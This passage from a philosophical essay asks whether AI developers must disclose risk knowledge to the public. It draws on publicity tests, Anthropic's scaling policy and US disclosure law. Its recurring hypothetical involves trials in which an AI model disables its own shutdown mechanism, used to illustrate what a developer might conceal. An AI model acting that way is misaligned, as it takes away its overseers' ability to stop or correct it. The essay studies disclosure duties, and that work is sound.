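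A defender of the individual ground might answer that people make other choices based on such news. Someone who thought a catastrophe likely might retire early or decide not to have children. These choices are serious enough to give her some claim to be told. But she would need only a rough idea of how likely the catastrophe was and how soon it might come. A legislature, unlike her, would need to know which shutdown mechanism failed and what the engineers had tried.

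Shrader-Frechette constructed a case that points the other way. Toxic gas is leaking at a chemical plant, and the night foreman must decide whether to tell the sheriff, who would evacuate the town. If he stays silent and a crew repairs the leak within half an hour, nobody is frightened and the workers get a bonus. If he stays silent and the repair fails, ten residents of a nearby nursing home die. The foreman treats success and failure as equally likely and assigns a value to each outcome. He keeps quiet because silence has an expected value of 11 and telling the sheriff has an expected value of 10.

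She uses the case mainly to criticise this way of making decisions. She thinks the foreman is wrong partly because the ten residents have a right to know the risk they face, and that right does not depend on self-government. Half an hour is far too short for any public decision, and the residents need the warning so that somebody can move them. The rest of the town could not waive the warning for them, even by a large majority anxious to protect the plant's jobs.

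AI products can raise the same kind of problem. If a developer discovers that its chatbot gives dangerous advice to people who take a particular uncommon medicine, those people need to know that day. The danger does not affect all members of the community, so it lies outside step 1 of the democratic argument, and a legislature might reasonably have more urgent business. A duty of disclosure based only on the democratic ground would serve these users badly.

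### Does the community's claim reduce to its members' interests?

It may seem puzzling that a community could have a claim to information, because a community has no life of its own that could go well or badly. On one view, the community's claim is just the sum of its members' interests. Each citizen has a modest interest in a well-informed public decision about a danger to her life. One citizen's interest might be too slight to oblige a company to publish anything, but the combined interests of several hundred million citizens are enough.

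The opposite position is that a community's claim to information is more than the sum of its members' individual claims. Suppose a developer told every adult in the country about its shutdown trials, but told them separately and bound each of them to secrecy. Everyone could use the information in their private plans, but nobody could raise it at a meeting, write to a newspaper or ask a candidate about it. The community would be no better able to decide than before, which suggests that it has a claim to information its members can discuss together.

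Those who would reduce the collective ground to individual interests can explain this case by describing those interests more fully. Each citizen has an interest in discussing common dangers openly with others and in having an equal part in the decision, and the secrecy agreements would set back that interest for everyone. This seems a good answer. It also gives up the simpler idea that people want information only to protect themselves, which is the idea that makes disclosure seem pointless when a danger is unavoidable. The right that Mushkani and colleagues describe belongs to both individuals and communities, which fits either position.

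The dispute matters even when secrecy hurts nobody. Suppose the developer repairs the shutdown fault a week after the legislature votes against licensing, and no accident ever happens. If citizens' only interest was in their safety, they have no complaint left. But if they also had an interest in deciding together, or if the community has a claim of its own, the developer wronged them by not telling the legislature the result before it voted.

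## Publicity tests and developers' internal risk policies

A developer that hid a shutdown fault from a legislature might reply that it had good reasons for silence and could have defended them publicly. On this view, a company needs a policy that it could defend if the policy were published, but it does not have to publish anything. Philosophers call this standard hypothetical publicity, whereas actual publicity requires disclosure. The choice between them matters for a developer's internal risk policy, which sets out which dangers it tests for, how much risk it accepts and whom it tells.

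### Kant's test

The best-known version of hypothetical publicity comes from Immanuel Kant's *Perpetual Peace* (1795). In the second appendix, he wrote that an action affecting other people's rights is wrong if its maxim, the principle on which the person acts, is incompatible with publicity. He thought this was the case if announcing the maxim would defeat its purpose or inevitably turn everyone against the plan. He believed such universal opposition could arise only because the maxim threatened everyone with injustice.

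One of Kant's examples is a large state that wants to annex a small neighbour whose land divides the large state's territory. If the large state announced that it annexes small states that are in its way, the small states would unite or rival powers would compete for the land, and the plan would fail. Kant took the fact that announcing the maxim would defeat the plan as a sign that the maxim was unjust.

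A maxim that fails Kant's publicity test is wrong, but one that passes may still be wrong for other reasons. The test judges maxims rather than single acts or private motives, which leaves some room for actual secrecy, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Publicity* (2005) explains. The test is also hypothetical, since Kant had in mind an ideal, rational public, and nobody has to present the maxim to a real one.

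That is why the test cannot replace step 2 of the democratic argument, which requires that a community be able to obtain the knowledge relevant to its decisions. Suppose a developer publishes only the results its customers ask about, and no customer asks about shutdown. The developer could announce this maxim without losing anything. But if it never did, the legislature would vote without knowing there was a result to ask for.

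### Secret morality and the case for actual disclosure

Henry Sidgwick, a utilitarian who judged actions by how much happiness they produce overall, argued in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874) that it can be right to do in secret what would be wrong to do openly. He thought society could openly permit celibacy because most people would still want to marry, but if everyone accepted that people may lie when they like, the dislike of lying that keeps it rare would fade. A utilitarian might therefore tell a useful lie but should not advertise the principle behind it. Sidgwick added that people who believe secrecy can make an action right should keep that belief fairly quiet too.

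A developer could reason the same way. It might expect news of a shutdown fault to cause panic and a hasty ban, and conclude that the public is better off without the news and without knowing that the company makes such judgments.

The argument for secrecy works only if those who keep the secret have better judgment than those they keep it from. In a 1996 essay on publicity, discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the legal philosopher David Luban answers that even if few people are wise and few people lead, it does not follow that the leaders are wise. Whether they are depends on how they were selected. Boards choose chief executives largely for their ability to run a business, which is weak evidence of good judgment about what the public can bear to hear.

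Luban also separates several levels of publicity. At the lowest level, each person knows something or can find it out. At the next, each also knows that the others know. At the highest, people actively debate it. Telling every adult separately, under a promise of secrecy, would reach only the lowest level. A long technical report on a company's website may not get much beyond that level, since a voter who finds it has no reason to think anyone else has.

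His case for actual disclosure is practical. The best way to get officials to make policies that could withstand publicity is to make it likely that the policies will be made public. John Stuart Mill, writing earlier about voters, similarly argued that having to account for their actions forces people to work out beforehand how they could defend them. The point seems at least as strong for companies. A developer that applies a hypothetical test in private is judging its own case, and it may make a good deal of money if it passes.

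### What Rawls asks of a company's rules

John Rawls used publicity in two ways. His publicity condition applies to principles of justice for the basic structure of society, meaning its main political and economic institutions. Citizens must be able to know these principles and to know that others know them. The principles must also be definite enough to follow, depend only on facts that people can find out, and allow people to check roughly how far others comply. Under his idea of public reason, people who use political power should justify its use with reasons that all citizens, as free and equal, could reasonably be expected to accept. He did not have a company's rules or test results in mind in either case.

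An internal risk policy is not part of the basic structure, so the publicity condition does not apply to it directly. Public reason applies once the state gives such a policy legal force. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) reports that California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own published framework, although what counts as a violation is unclear. A legislator who supports letting developers write the rules they must obey needs a reason that others could accept, such as the difficulty of putting fast-changing technical tests into a statute. One company's profits would not be enough. Philosophers disagree about whether public reason covers all laws or only constitutional essentials, and on the narrower view the legislator might not need such a reason. The philosopher Seth Lazar, by contrast,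 wants a publicity requirement for governing power even when a private firm holds it.

The publicity condition can still be used to judge rules that other people rely on. The philosopher G. A. Cohen thought it too strict even for principles of justice. He pointed out that everyone in wartime Britain was expected to "do his bit", though nobody could have said exactly how much sacrifice that required. A developer might defend a vague promise to take safety seriously in the same way. But a person who makes a large sacrifice can reasonably want assurance that others are making theirs. Stopping work on a model is expensive, and a developer that stops will want to know whether its rivals have stopped too, so good faith that nobody can check is of little use.

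### Hiding results from regulators and hiding recipes from attackers

A developer might adopt the maxim "we withhold dangerous test results until release so that regulators cannot delay us". If it announced this, any regulator with the power to ask for the results earlier would do so, and the plan would fail, which makes the maxim unjust by Kant's publicity test.

A plan can depend on secrecy without being wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a state that announces the day of a police raid on a local mafia and finds that everyone has gone into hiding. The need for secrecy does not make the raid unjust.

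The usual reply is that the rule for keeping secrets must be public. The police can hide the date of a raid while everyone knows, and can debate, the rule that allows this. American agencies go further when they give a Glomar response, refusing to confirm or deny that they have a document because the answer would reveal what the requester wanted to know. Citizens can accept this practice if they have been able to discuss the permitted grounds for it and someone independent can check how the agency applies them.

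The maxim "We withhold attack details so that they are not copied" easily passes a publicity test. A developer can publish it without helping attackers, and the people it protects have good reason to agree, as they do when governments keep bomb designs secret. But the maxim covers only the details, not the fact that a model helps with a certain kind of attack. Where disclosing even that fact would reveal too much to attackers, an outsider with full access would have to confirm that the secret is of the permitted kind.

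Moving to a more general rule lets almost any maxim pass if it is worded vaguely enough. The developer that wanted to avoid regulators could say instead, "we time our disclosures to protect legitimate business plans". Nobody has settled how general a maxim should be for the test. A partial remedy is to require developers to include their real purpose in the maxim, since Kant was testing the principle on which a person acts. If the developer is waiting so that regulators cannot intervene, its maxim has to include that.

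As another remedy, Luban suggests asking what would defeat the plan. An announced plan's failure is a sign of injustice only if whatever defeats it has some moral justification. Criminals who flee a raid have no right to escape, but regulators who hold back a dangerous model are doing their job. I find this the most convincing moral distinction between the two cases, but it has a drawback.

Applying the publicity test to developers' internal risk policies requires a prior view of when regulators are justified in interfering, so the test is no longer as simple as Kant claimed.

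Publicity tests can also fail to constrain powerful actors. Kant said that a ruler with irresistible power can openly threaten to execute rebels because he loses nothing by saying so, and he conceded that nobody with decidedly superior power needs to hide their plans. Likewise, where no regulator can delay a release, a developer could publish its intention to keep regulators in the dark and still carry it out. Its maxim would pass the test only because nobody could stop it. The test should therefore be whether the people affected would have good reason to object, even if they could not act on the objection. Actual publication has an advantage over a thought experiment here, because legislators who read the developer's statement might create a regulator with the power to delay releases.

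Anthropic has published its rules for withholding information about risks. Under its voluntary *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*, which took effect on 24 February 2026, the company issues Risk Reports every three to six months and may remove material from the public versions on grounds of legal duties, intellectual property, public safety or privacy. The public safety ground is close to the maxim about attack details. But the policy describes the list as incomplete, so readers cannot know all the grounds on which the company might withhold material.

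Outside reviewers, the main check, receive a nearly unredacted copy of the report and publish their opinion of the risks and of the company's redactions. Version 3.0 requires such a review only when a report covers a "highly capable" model and leaves out so much that a reader could not judge its conclusions. The company's own leadership and oversight bodies decide whether that is so. In April 2026 Anthropic allowed one of those bodies, its Long-Term Benefit Trust, to request reviews and approve the reviewers, which makes the check somewhat more independent of management.

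### Pausing only with a lead

A more contested maxim, "we will pause only if we hold a significant lead", comes from the same policy. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic had previously committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level. Version 3.0 made that commitment depend on competitors.

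Anthropic's promise to delay applies to highly capable models, which it defined as those that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one. If Anthropic has such a model or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it promises to delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise ends if the company no longer believes it has a significant lead.

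Anthropic also promises to delay if all competitors with such models can show that their risks are contained and Anthropic cannot yet match them. In an April update, it clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks a pause appropriate. The conditions therefore apply only to its promise to delay, and "only if" is too strong as a summary of its policy.

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change when it released the policy. Its tests had often failed to show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, which weakened the public case for action. American politics had turned against regulation. Some safeguards that more capable models would need might be impossible for one company to achieve alone. The policy itself gives most weight to a collective action problem. If careful developers stop while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace of development, and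 the careful ones lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, repeats this reason.

The company met the demand for actual publicity by publishing the maxim, and publication does not defeat the maxim's purpose. It is harder to say whether people exposed to the risk have good reason to object. Suppose two equally advanced developers both adopt Anthropic's conditions. Neither has a lead, and neither can show that its risks are contained, so neither has promised to stop. Both continue, even if each would have stopped if the other had. The promise does not apply in a close race, when the pressure to cut corners is probably greatest.

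Before Anthropic published version 3.0, Stelling and colleagues assessed twelve developers' frameworks and gave Anthropic's the highest score, 34 percent, against a median of 18 percent. They warned that measuring risk against competitors could let standards fall across the industry. They also criticized developers for weakening commitments without clear justification, but that criticism would be unfair to version 3.0, because Anthropic explained its reasons at length.

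Anthropic can answer that a pause by one company might not make anyone safer, and that it wants governments or other outside bodies to hold all developers to a common standard. This is a reasonable defence against the charge of injustice. It is also a good reason for legislators not to rely on voluntary promises, and they can see this because the company put its conditions in writing.

The lead condition does badly by Rawls's standard. The policy does not specify how large a "significant" lead is, and the size of any lead depends on unreleased models that rivals keep secret. Anthropic itself expects that it will often lack the information to tell whether the condition holds, so citizens have little chance of checking. The condition may also rarely apply. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that only a few months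 often separate the leading American companies.

Kant also imagined a state that releases itself from its promises whenever its survival is at stake, and observed that if it published this maxim, nobody would ally with it. A promise to pause is similarly worth less if the company will withdraw it once competition becomes too strong. Anthropic had always said that it would revise the policy, but the public could not tell from this which pressures would lead it to do so. In version 3.0, Anthropic promises less than in earlier versions and is more candid about the limits of its promise.

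The company has since slowed down anyway. On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that it had paused the general release of new advanced models and moved the early training of its next model from November to January, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. He said that no safety or security risk had prompted the delay. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic's shares rose on the news. Investors therefore do not punish every delay, though one day's trading is weak evidence of how they would react to a longer delay.

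The delay shows that Anthropic will sometimes do more than it has promised, but it does not help outsiders predict when. HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic* reports that the company may extend the delay if it is dissatisfied with its progress in January, and quotes Amodei as saying that the public is entitled to know the company's thinking, actions and policy recommendations. In the announcement, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wrote that the risks of AI depend heavily on the choices of those who build it and of the societies that govern it. If so, those societies need the evidence behind the company's thinking as well as its conclusions. He also proposed that regulators be able to block training and releases. A developer that hid its results until release would be trying to escape that power.

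### Kogelmann's case for closed doors

Brian Kogelmann raises a different objection to publicity in *Secret Government* (2021), arguing that legislators often deliberate better in private. According to a review from the Independent Institute, he accepts that openness lets citizens check whether anyone is representing them and makes it harder for special interests to capture the government. But he argues that voters dislike politicians who change their minds, so legislators lose support when they concede a point in public. In private, they can compromise and take criticism of their own proposals seriously, and the public sees only the result.

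His example is the convention that drafted the US Constitution in 1787. James Madison defended the convention's secrecy on similar grounds, although campaigners for open records like to quote his later warning about popular information. He said that if the members had committed themselves publicly at the start, they would have felt bound to hold their positions.

This argument supports hiding who said what during a debate, but not the facts under debate. A committee that meets in private needs a developer's test results as much as one that meets on television, and perhaps more, because outsiders cannot correct its mistakes. Voters can also learn that a model is dangerous without reading a transcript of their representatives' discussion.

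Kogelmann's argument does apply to one kind of risk knowledge, the doubts of a developer's own staff. Engineers who expect every internal message to become public may stop writing their doubts down. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Ellen Meade and David Stasavage found a similar effect at the US Federal Reserve, where experts with careers to protect were less likely to voice dissent when deliberations were public. The philosopher Onora O'Neill has also warned that public reports may underplay sensitive information.

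A developer could reduce this problem by disclosing the substance of a disagreement without the transcript. It might report that half the safety team expected a safeguard to fail, and why, but leave out the names. But in a team of six, managers could easily guess who had objected, so the engineers would also need protection from retaliation.

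## Whether democratic transparency duties bind private firms

Even if citizens have a claim to learn that half of a safety team expects a safeguard to fail, getting that information from the company may be the government's job. A company's managers, unlike officials, work for its owners, not the public. On this view, the first four steps of the democratic argument show only that legislatures should require companies to disclose what they know about risks, and a developer that obeys every lawful demand has no further duty to disclose.

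Under Step 5, developers should also volunteer what they know. Legislators cannot ask about a shutdown fault they have never heard of, so their demands for information will often fail. This does not yet explain why the company must make up for the failure. The explanation must come from the company's own position. Political theorists have proposed several explanations, which differ on whether a company owes disclosure only to people it governs or also to people it endangers.

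### Power that governs

Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, looks at power wherever it occurs, not only in the state. He defines power as the ability to shape other people's prospects, options and attitudes when they cannot do the same to you. Governing is a narrower concept that means settling, implementing and enforcing the norms by which an institution functions. Private companies sometimes govern too. For example, governments have largely left the enforcement of online copyright to digital platforms, which avoid liability if they promptly block pirated material. To keep their costs down, the platforms block more than the law requires. In Lazar's view, they are rewriting copyright law without authorisation.

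Lazar thinks good results are not enough to make governing power legitimate, because people have reason to overthrow even a wise and benign dictator. The powerful must also follow proper procedures and have the right to rule. He adds a publicity requirement, under which reasonably competent members of the community must be able to determine whether those conditions hold. In one of his arguments, he compares authorising power to giving consent. Both mean little when uninformed, and you cannot sensibly withdraw either if you can't tell whether it is still in force.

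Lazar imagines a town that uses a secret computer system to pick 100 litter constables at random and keeps no record of the choice. The next day, one of them orders you to pick up some litter. The constable cannot prove the appointment, and you have no other way to check it. Lazar concludes that the town tried to give the constables authority and failed.

Building a dangerous model less clearly counts as governing. Lazar's restated thesis is that *if* AI systems exercise governing power, the community is entitled to the information it needs to judge that power. A developer's rules about which requests its chatbot refuses easily meet that condition. Training a model that might disable its own shutdown mechanism does not, because it sets no rule for anybody outside the company. It endangers people without governing them, as a driver does by speeding through a village.

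A developer's internal risk policy comes closer to governing. When a developer decides how much risk of catastrophe to accept, it makes a choice that affects everyone and that a regulator might otherwise make. If the state then enforces the policy, as California can, the developer has in effect written part of the law, much as the platforms did with copyright. Without such a statute, the policy binds only the company's own staff, and it is hard to call that government. Lazar holds that all power over others needs justification, and that the standards get stricter as the stakes rise, but he applies the publicity requirement only to high-stakes power that governs.

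Even where the requirement applies, it does not quite amount to a duty to volunteer information. Lazar wants the powerful to be able to explain which rules they applied, what evidence they used and who authorised them. For a risk policy, that evidence would include test results. But he asks them to explain a decision only if called on, so the requirement does not help when nobody knows to ask.

### Vital interests, democratic ideals and corporate privileges

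The political scientist Archon Fung argues that citizens should have access to information about an organisation in proportion to its power over their vital interests. An organisation can have this power without governing anyone. A chemical plant, for example, sets no rules for the people who live across the road, but it can kill them. By the same principle, a company that sells a spelling checker owes the public almost no information about it.

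The duty depends on the size of the danger, but the developer may be the only one who knows how large it is. A company could judge its model harmless and conclude that it has nothing to disclose. The duty would therefore have to depend at first on something outsiders can observe, such as how much computing power went into the model or what it can already do. Vital interests also have to include more than survival, which by itself supports only a duty to warn. The democratic ground also requires citizens to have a vital interest in helping to decide what their community does about the danger.

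Bruno appeals to three democratic ideals, which apply to a developer to different degrees. Representation applies least, since a developer acts for its owners and does not represent citizens. It still matters indirectly, because voters cannot judge how their representatives handled a danger that a company concealed from both. Liberty applies more, because people have reason to want to know about a danger that someone else controls and that could end all their plans. Equality perhaps gives the most direct support for a duty to disclose, since a company that alone knows which facts are missing from a debate has an advantage that ordinary citizens lack. These arguments hold even if the developer does not govern. But Bruno holds that the same ideals permit some concealment, including in deliberation and dissent.

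Another argument holds that a developer has duties because it is a corporation, whether or not it governs anyone. The state grants business corporations privileges that private contracts could not easily reproduce, so a corporation is more than a group of people using their own property. The political theorist David Ciepley uses this dependence on the state to question whether corporations are simply private.

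Limited liability is the privilege that matters most here. If a model caused damage costing more than the developer was worth, shareholders would lose only what they had invested, and victims or taxpayers would bear the remaining losses. They are in effect insuring the company, so they have a good claim to know what they are insuring. One weakness of this argument is that it would also cover a bakery with limited liability, but not a billionaire who trained the same model without forming a company. Another is that if disclosure is a condition of a public privilege, the state should presumably set that condition, and a company that has met every condition of its charter can say that it owes nothing more. The corporate argument therefore supports compulsory disclosure better than it supports a duty to disclose before anyone asks.

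### Must the public be able to tell?

Brinkmann (2023), in *The Intransparency of Political Legitimacy*, denies that legitimate power must be recognisable as legitimate. He calls a value transparent if anyone with average mental capacities could feasibly find out whether something has it. He argues that legitimacy is not transparent, because extreme injustice makes the exercise of power illegitimate and sometimes escapes notice. Some people in societies built on slavery or colonial exploitation, for example, were in no position to see the injustice.

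His other argument is that the idea of legitimacy exists so that people can criticise existing arrangements of power, and those arrangements influence what people can notice. If power were illegitimate only when everyone living under it could recognise it as illegitimate, criticism would be impossible in the societies that had deceived their members most thoroughly.

Brinkmann and Lazar may both be right. Brinkmann's first argument shows that power can be illegitimate even when nobody can tell that it is, while Lazar claims that power is legitimate only if people can tell that it is. Their views conflict only if citizens can never rule out hidden injustice. Citizens could then never confirm that any government is legitimate, so no government would meet Lazar's requirement. Lazar can reply that citizens need to check how the powerful make decisions and who authorised them, which is easier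 than checking that every result is just. He also thinks legitimacy comes in degrees.

Brinkmann argues that people who fall back on requiring only a degree of transparency, and so accept some opacity, have turned transparency from a strict requirement into one aim among several. This seems correct, and the democratic argument should accept it. A sufficiently good reason for secrecy can then outweigh the community's claim to disclosure, but somebody has to give that reason.

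He also offers a more direct counterexample, suggesting that a radical feminist government might have the right to rule even if some sexist citizens could not come to see that it did. But those citizens are kept from knowing by their own prejudice, whereas a developer that withholds a test result is itself keeping citizens from knowing and could choose to disclose it.

The five steps also depend on a weaker requirement than Lazar's. A community must be able to get the facts it needs to decide about a technology, but its citizens need not be able to verify the legitimacy of everyone with power over them. Someone could accept all of Brinkmann's conclusions and still think a vote on licensing was defective because a company had hidden the shutdown result. Brinkmann himself begins with Anthony, a conscript whose country is fighting a just war for reasons its leaders keep secret, and finds it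 morally troubling, "to say the least", to force him to fight.

### Property, trade secrets and lawful silence

Companies have moral claims of their own. A libertarian might say that owners may use their property as they like, and keep information about it to themselves, as long as they violate nobody's rights, and that silence by itself takes nothing from anyone. But the developer is withholding information about something it is doing to other people. Similarly, a man who keeps a tiger cannot treat the broken lock on its cage as a private matter. Lazar understands liberty as protection from wrongful interference and from the risk of it, so on his account the neighbours' liberty is at stake as well as the owner's.

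A more specific objection is that disclosure would reveal trade secrets. A developer might spend millions discovering that a certain training method produces a dangerous fault, and publishing the details would give its rivals that knowledge for free. This is a real loss, but the company can usually report the fault without describing the method. If it can't, it could explain the fault to elected representatives in confidence. Lazar thinks the armed forces owe representatives this kind of explanation, in a secure setting, for military uses of AI. Trade secrecy is no reason, however, to protect a company from losing customers who learn that its product is dangerous.

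Elon Musk's company xAI, since renamed SpaceXAI, is challenging in court AB 2013, a California law that requires developers to publish a summary of the data used to train their models. The company argues that publication would reveal its trade secrets and so take its property without compensation. According to Mondaq's *When Courts Become The Regulator*, the trial judge accepted that training datasets could be trade secrets, but found that xAI had offered generalities about the industry instead of showing what was distinctive about its own data. The case concerns training data, not risk knowledge, but a developer could make the same trade-secret objection to publishing safety tests.

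OpenAI and Anthropic had already posted their summaries, which is some evidence that companies can obey the law without giving away secrets, though xAI may still have secrets to protect. CAIDP, an advocacy group that supports the law, adds in *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026) that xAI is claiming some material it obtained from other people as its own secret.

A company could accept all this and still argue that its silence wrongs nobody until a legislature asks for the information. Laws are made by accountable people and specify in advance what every competitor must report. A company that decides for itself what the public needs to know is taking on a political role that no one gave it. Also, almost everyone knows something relevant to some public decision. Landlords know things about housing that a city council would like to know, but we don't usually think they must all volunteer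 that information.

This objection is right that a duty to volunteer everything relevant would have no limit, but it is weaker when the legislature did not ask because the company stayed silent. A developer that has concealed the reason for a reporting law cannot treat the absence of one as the community's considered decision. If legislators instead learned roughly what kinds of worrying results developers hold, debated the matter openly, and decided not to require disclosure, the community would have used its right to decide. The developer would then no longer owe the public those results on the democratic ground, although it might still owe a warning to particular people in danger.

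### What American courts allow a state to demand

In the United States, the Constitution may prevent a legislature from requiring firms to disclose risks. Courts treat a law that makes a company publish information as a regulation of the company's speech. How strictly a court reviews the law depends largely on whether it regards the required statement as commercial speech, roughly speech connected with a business transaction. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) sets out three standards, two of them named after Supreme Court cases.

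| Standard | Where courts apply it | What the state must show |
|---|---|---|
| *Zauderer* | Commercial disclosures that are purely factual and uncontroversial | A reasonable relation to a substantial interest, without undue burden |
| *Central Hudson* | Other commercial speech | The law directly advances a substantial interest and is no more extensive than necessary |
| Strict scrutiny | Compelled speech that is not commercial | The law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest |

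Most disclosure laws survive review under *Zauderer*, while few laws of any kind survive strict scrutiny. Courts usually applied *Zauderer* to factual disclosures by businesses, but *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018) made that less certain. In that case, the Supreme Court struck down a California law requiring disclosures by crisis pregnancy centers. The Court refused to apply *Zauderer* because abortion was not an "uncontroversial" topic, so companies can now argue that *Zauderer* does not cover even plain facts if the subject is disputed.

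In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, blocked a California law that made social media companies report on their content moderation. The judges suggested that a state could require companies to publish their existing policies, but this law went further by making them report on hate speech, misinformation and other contested topics in categories the state had chosen. Courts have also struck down compulsory cancer warnings about acrylamide and glyphosate, on the ground that scientists disagreed about the risk.

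That reasoning creates a problem for AI disclosure, because experts disagree about most of AI's gravest dangers. A state would find it hardest to compel warnings about these disputed dangers, but legislators especially need the companies' evidence on them. A requirement to disclose test results may be easier to defend than a required warning, since a company can report what happened in 500 trials without taking a position on what it means.

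A ruling on climate disclosure supports this distinction. On 9 November 2026, in *Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez*, the Ninth Circuit let California require large companies to report the greenhouse gases from their own operations and from the energy they buy. Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) explains that the court held two other requirements probably unconstitutional. One covered the emissions of suppliers, customers and other third parties. The other required reports on climate-related financial risk, which the court thought would force companies to make predictions and value judgments on a politically contested subject.

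The decision is preliminary, and the judges split 2–1. According to National Law Review's *Ninth Circuit Limits California Climate Disclosure Laws* (2026), Judge Bennett would have blocked all the emissions reports, reasoning that information does not become commercial speech merely because investors might find it useful.

If courts treat AI in the same way, a count of shutdown failures will resemble a company's report of its own emissions, because both describe facts about its operations. An estimate of the chance of catastrophe, or an account of the safety team's doubts, will be more like a climate-risk report. States could then compel disclosure of only part of what this argument counts as risk knowledge, and forecasts and doubts would be the hardest to obtain. States might have more success requesting a developer's existing documents than making it write new assessments, though no court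 has settled that for AI.

xAI's challenge to AB 2013, California's training-data disclosure law, may clarify some of this. On 4 March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law. He thought the required summaries were probably commercial speech because they help people compare the models on the market. But he applied *Central Hudson* instead of *Zauderer*, a test that is easier for the state to meet, and warned that xAI might yet win. Atkins (2026) reported in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law* that the Ninth Circuit judges appeared sceptical of xAI's case at the appeal hearing on 18 November. They had published no decision by 28 November, according to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026). A broad ruling for xAI could endanger laws that do concern risk, including California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE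 Act, according to Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*.

These cases also favour the individual ground over the democratic one. Transformer reports that California defends AB 2013 as a way to give consumers accurate information when they choose what to buy, and in the climate case the court relied partly on the needs of investors. Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), which describes a brief in support of transparency, mentions people's decisions "as both consumers and citizens". But a disclosure that matters to voters and not to buyers or investors may well have to pass strict scrutiny. Legislators who want disclosure for the sake of self-government therefore have a reason to present it as help for consumers, and perhaps to require only what serves that purpose.

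A developer may have a moral duty to speak even if it has a right not to be forced to, just as people have a legal right to break many promises they ought to keep. The limits on compulsion also weaken the view that disclosure is the state's business alone, since that view assumes the state can demand what the public needs. If courts prevent a legislature from demanding a developer's forecasts, the public may have to rely on the developer to volunteer them. In the climate case, the Ninth Circuit suggested voluntary reporting, state estimates, and direct regulation as alternatives to compelled disclosure. Government tests of AI models could replace some company reports, but officials would need access to the models, and they would still not learn what the company's own staff feared.

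### When a developer should volunteer what it knows

A developer can have this duty without governing anyone. It has the duty if it is creating a serious danger that people cannot avoid by refusing its products, knows something about the danger that could affect a public decision and that others cannot count on finding out, and can share that knowledge without an unreasonable burden. Where publication would help attackers or reveal a genuine trade secret, the developer should tell the public's representatives in confidence, and tell the public that it has done so if that is safe. The duty lapses if the community has decided, with a fair idea of what it is giving up, to leave such knowledge with the companies, and it returns if the facts change enough to make that decision out of date.

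These conditions exclude bakeries, landlords and probably most AI companies, whose products endanger only their users or nobody. They do cover a billionaire who trains a frontier model without forming a corporation. A developer also governs if the state enforces its internal risk policy or has left it to set the rules. It then owes the public its test results and an explanation of why it accepted that level of risk, who made the decision, and on what authority.

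## How information affects the quality of collective decisions

A developer that explains why it accepted a risk respects the public's claim to decide, and may also help the public decide well. The quality of decisions matters to supporters of epistemic democracy, who hold that democracy is justified partly by its tendency to reach good ones. If that tendency depends on facts that only developers hold, secrecy weakens this reason for letting the public decide.

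The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson compares three explanations of this tendency in *The Epistemology of Democracy* (2006). The Marquis de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century French mathematician, worked out how often a majority vote gets the right answer. Lu Hong and Scott Page modelled what happens when people who think differently work on the same problem. John Dewey, the American pragmatist, saw democracy as a community's way of trying out policies and correcting its mistakes. These explanations rely on different kinds of information, so a developer that withholds information harms collective decisions differently under each.

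### Condorcet's majorities

Condorcet's jury theorem, published in 1785, applies to a group choosing between two answers, one of which is correct. If each voter has the same better-than-even chance of being right, independent of whether the others are right, then a majority is more likely to be right than any single voter, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as the group grows.

If 101 voters are each right with probability 0.55, about 56 of them will be right on average, with a standard deviation of about 5. A correct majority needs 51, about one standard deviation below the average, so the majority is right about 84 percent of the time. With 1,001 such voters, the figure is 99.9 percent.

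If each voter is right with probability 0.45, the majority in a group of 101 is right only about 16 percent of the time, and the majority in a group of 1,001 almost never is. Adding voters improves the result only if each voter is more likely to be right than wrong.

In this model, information means whatever each voter knows and concludes separately. A firm that withholds some of it can take voters from more accurate than chance to less accurate than chance. In a referendum on whether a new AI model is safe enough to release without a licence, for example, the developer might publish twenty reassuring test results and leave out the one in which the model disabled its shutdown mechanism. A conscientious voter who reads the report may then be more likely to get the answer wrong than someone who ignored it and guessed. A drop of ten percentage points in each voter's accuracy can turn a majority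 that is usually right into one that is usually wrong.

The theorem also assumes that there is a correct answer. It is a matter of fact whether a model can disable its shutdown mechanism, but the decision to license the model also depends on values, such as how much risk is worth taking for faster medical research. Some philosophers doubt that questions about values have correct answers, but voters who disagree about values still need the facts.

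### When everyone relies on the same record

Real voters rarely satisfy Condorcet's independence condition. A secret ballot stops them from copying each other, but as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains, voters who have read the same evidence can still make the same mistake. Dietrich and List's *A Model of Jury Decisions Where All Jurors Have the Same Evidence* (2004) gives the example of an innocent person's hair that the wind blows to a crime scene. Every juror sees the same hair, so adding jurors provides no new evidence that could correct the mistake.

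They show the dependence with another example. If you knew that a defendant was guilty and learned that the first ten jurors had voted to acquit, you would infer that the evidence in court was misleading and expect the eleventh juror to get it wrong too. If the votes were independent in Condorcet's sense, you could learn nothing about the eleventh from the first ten.

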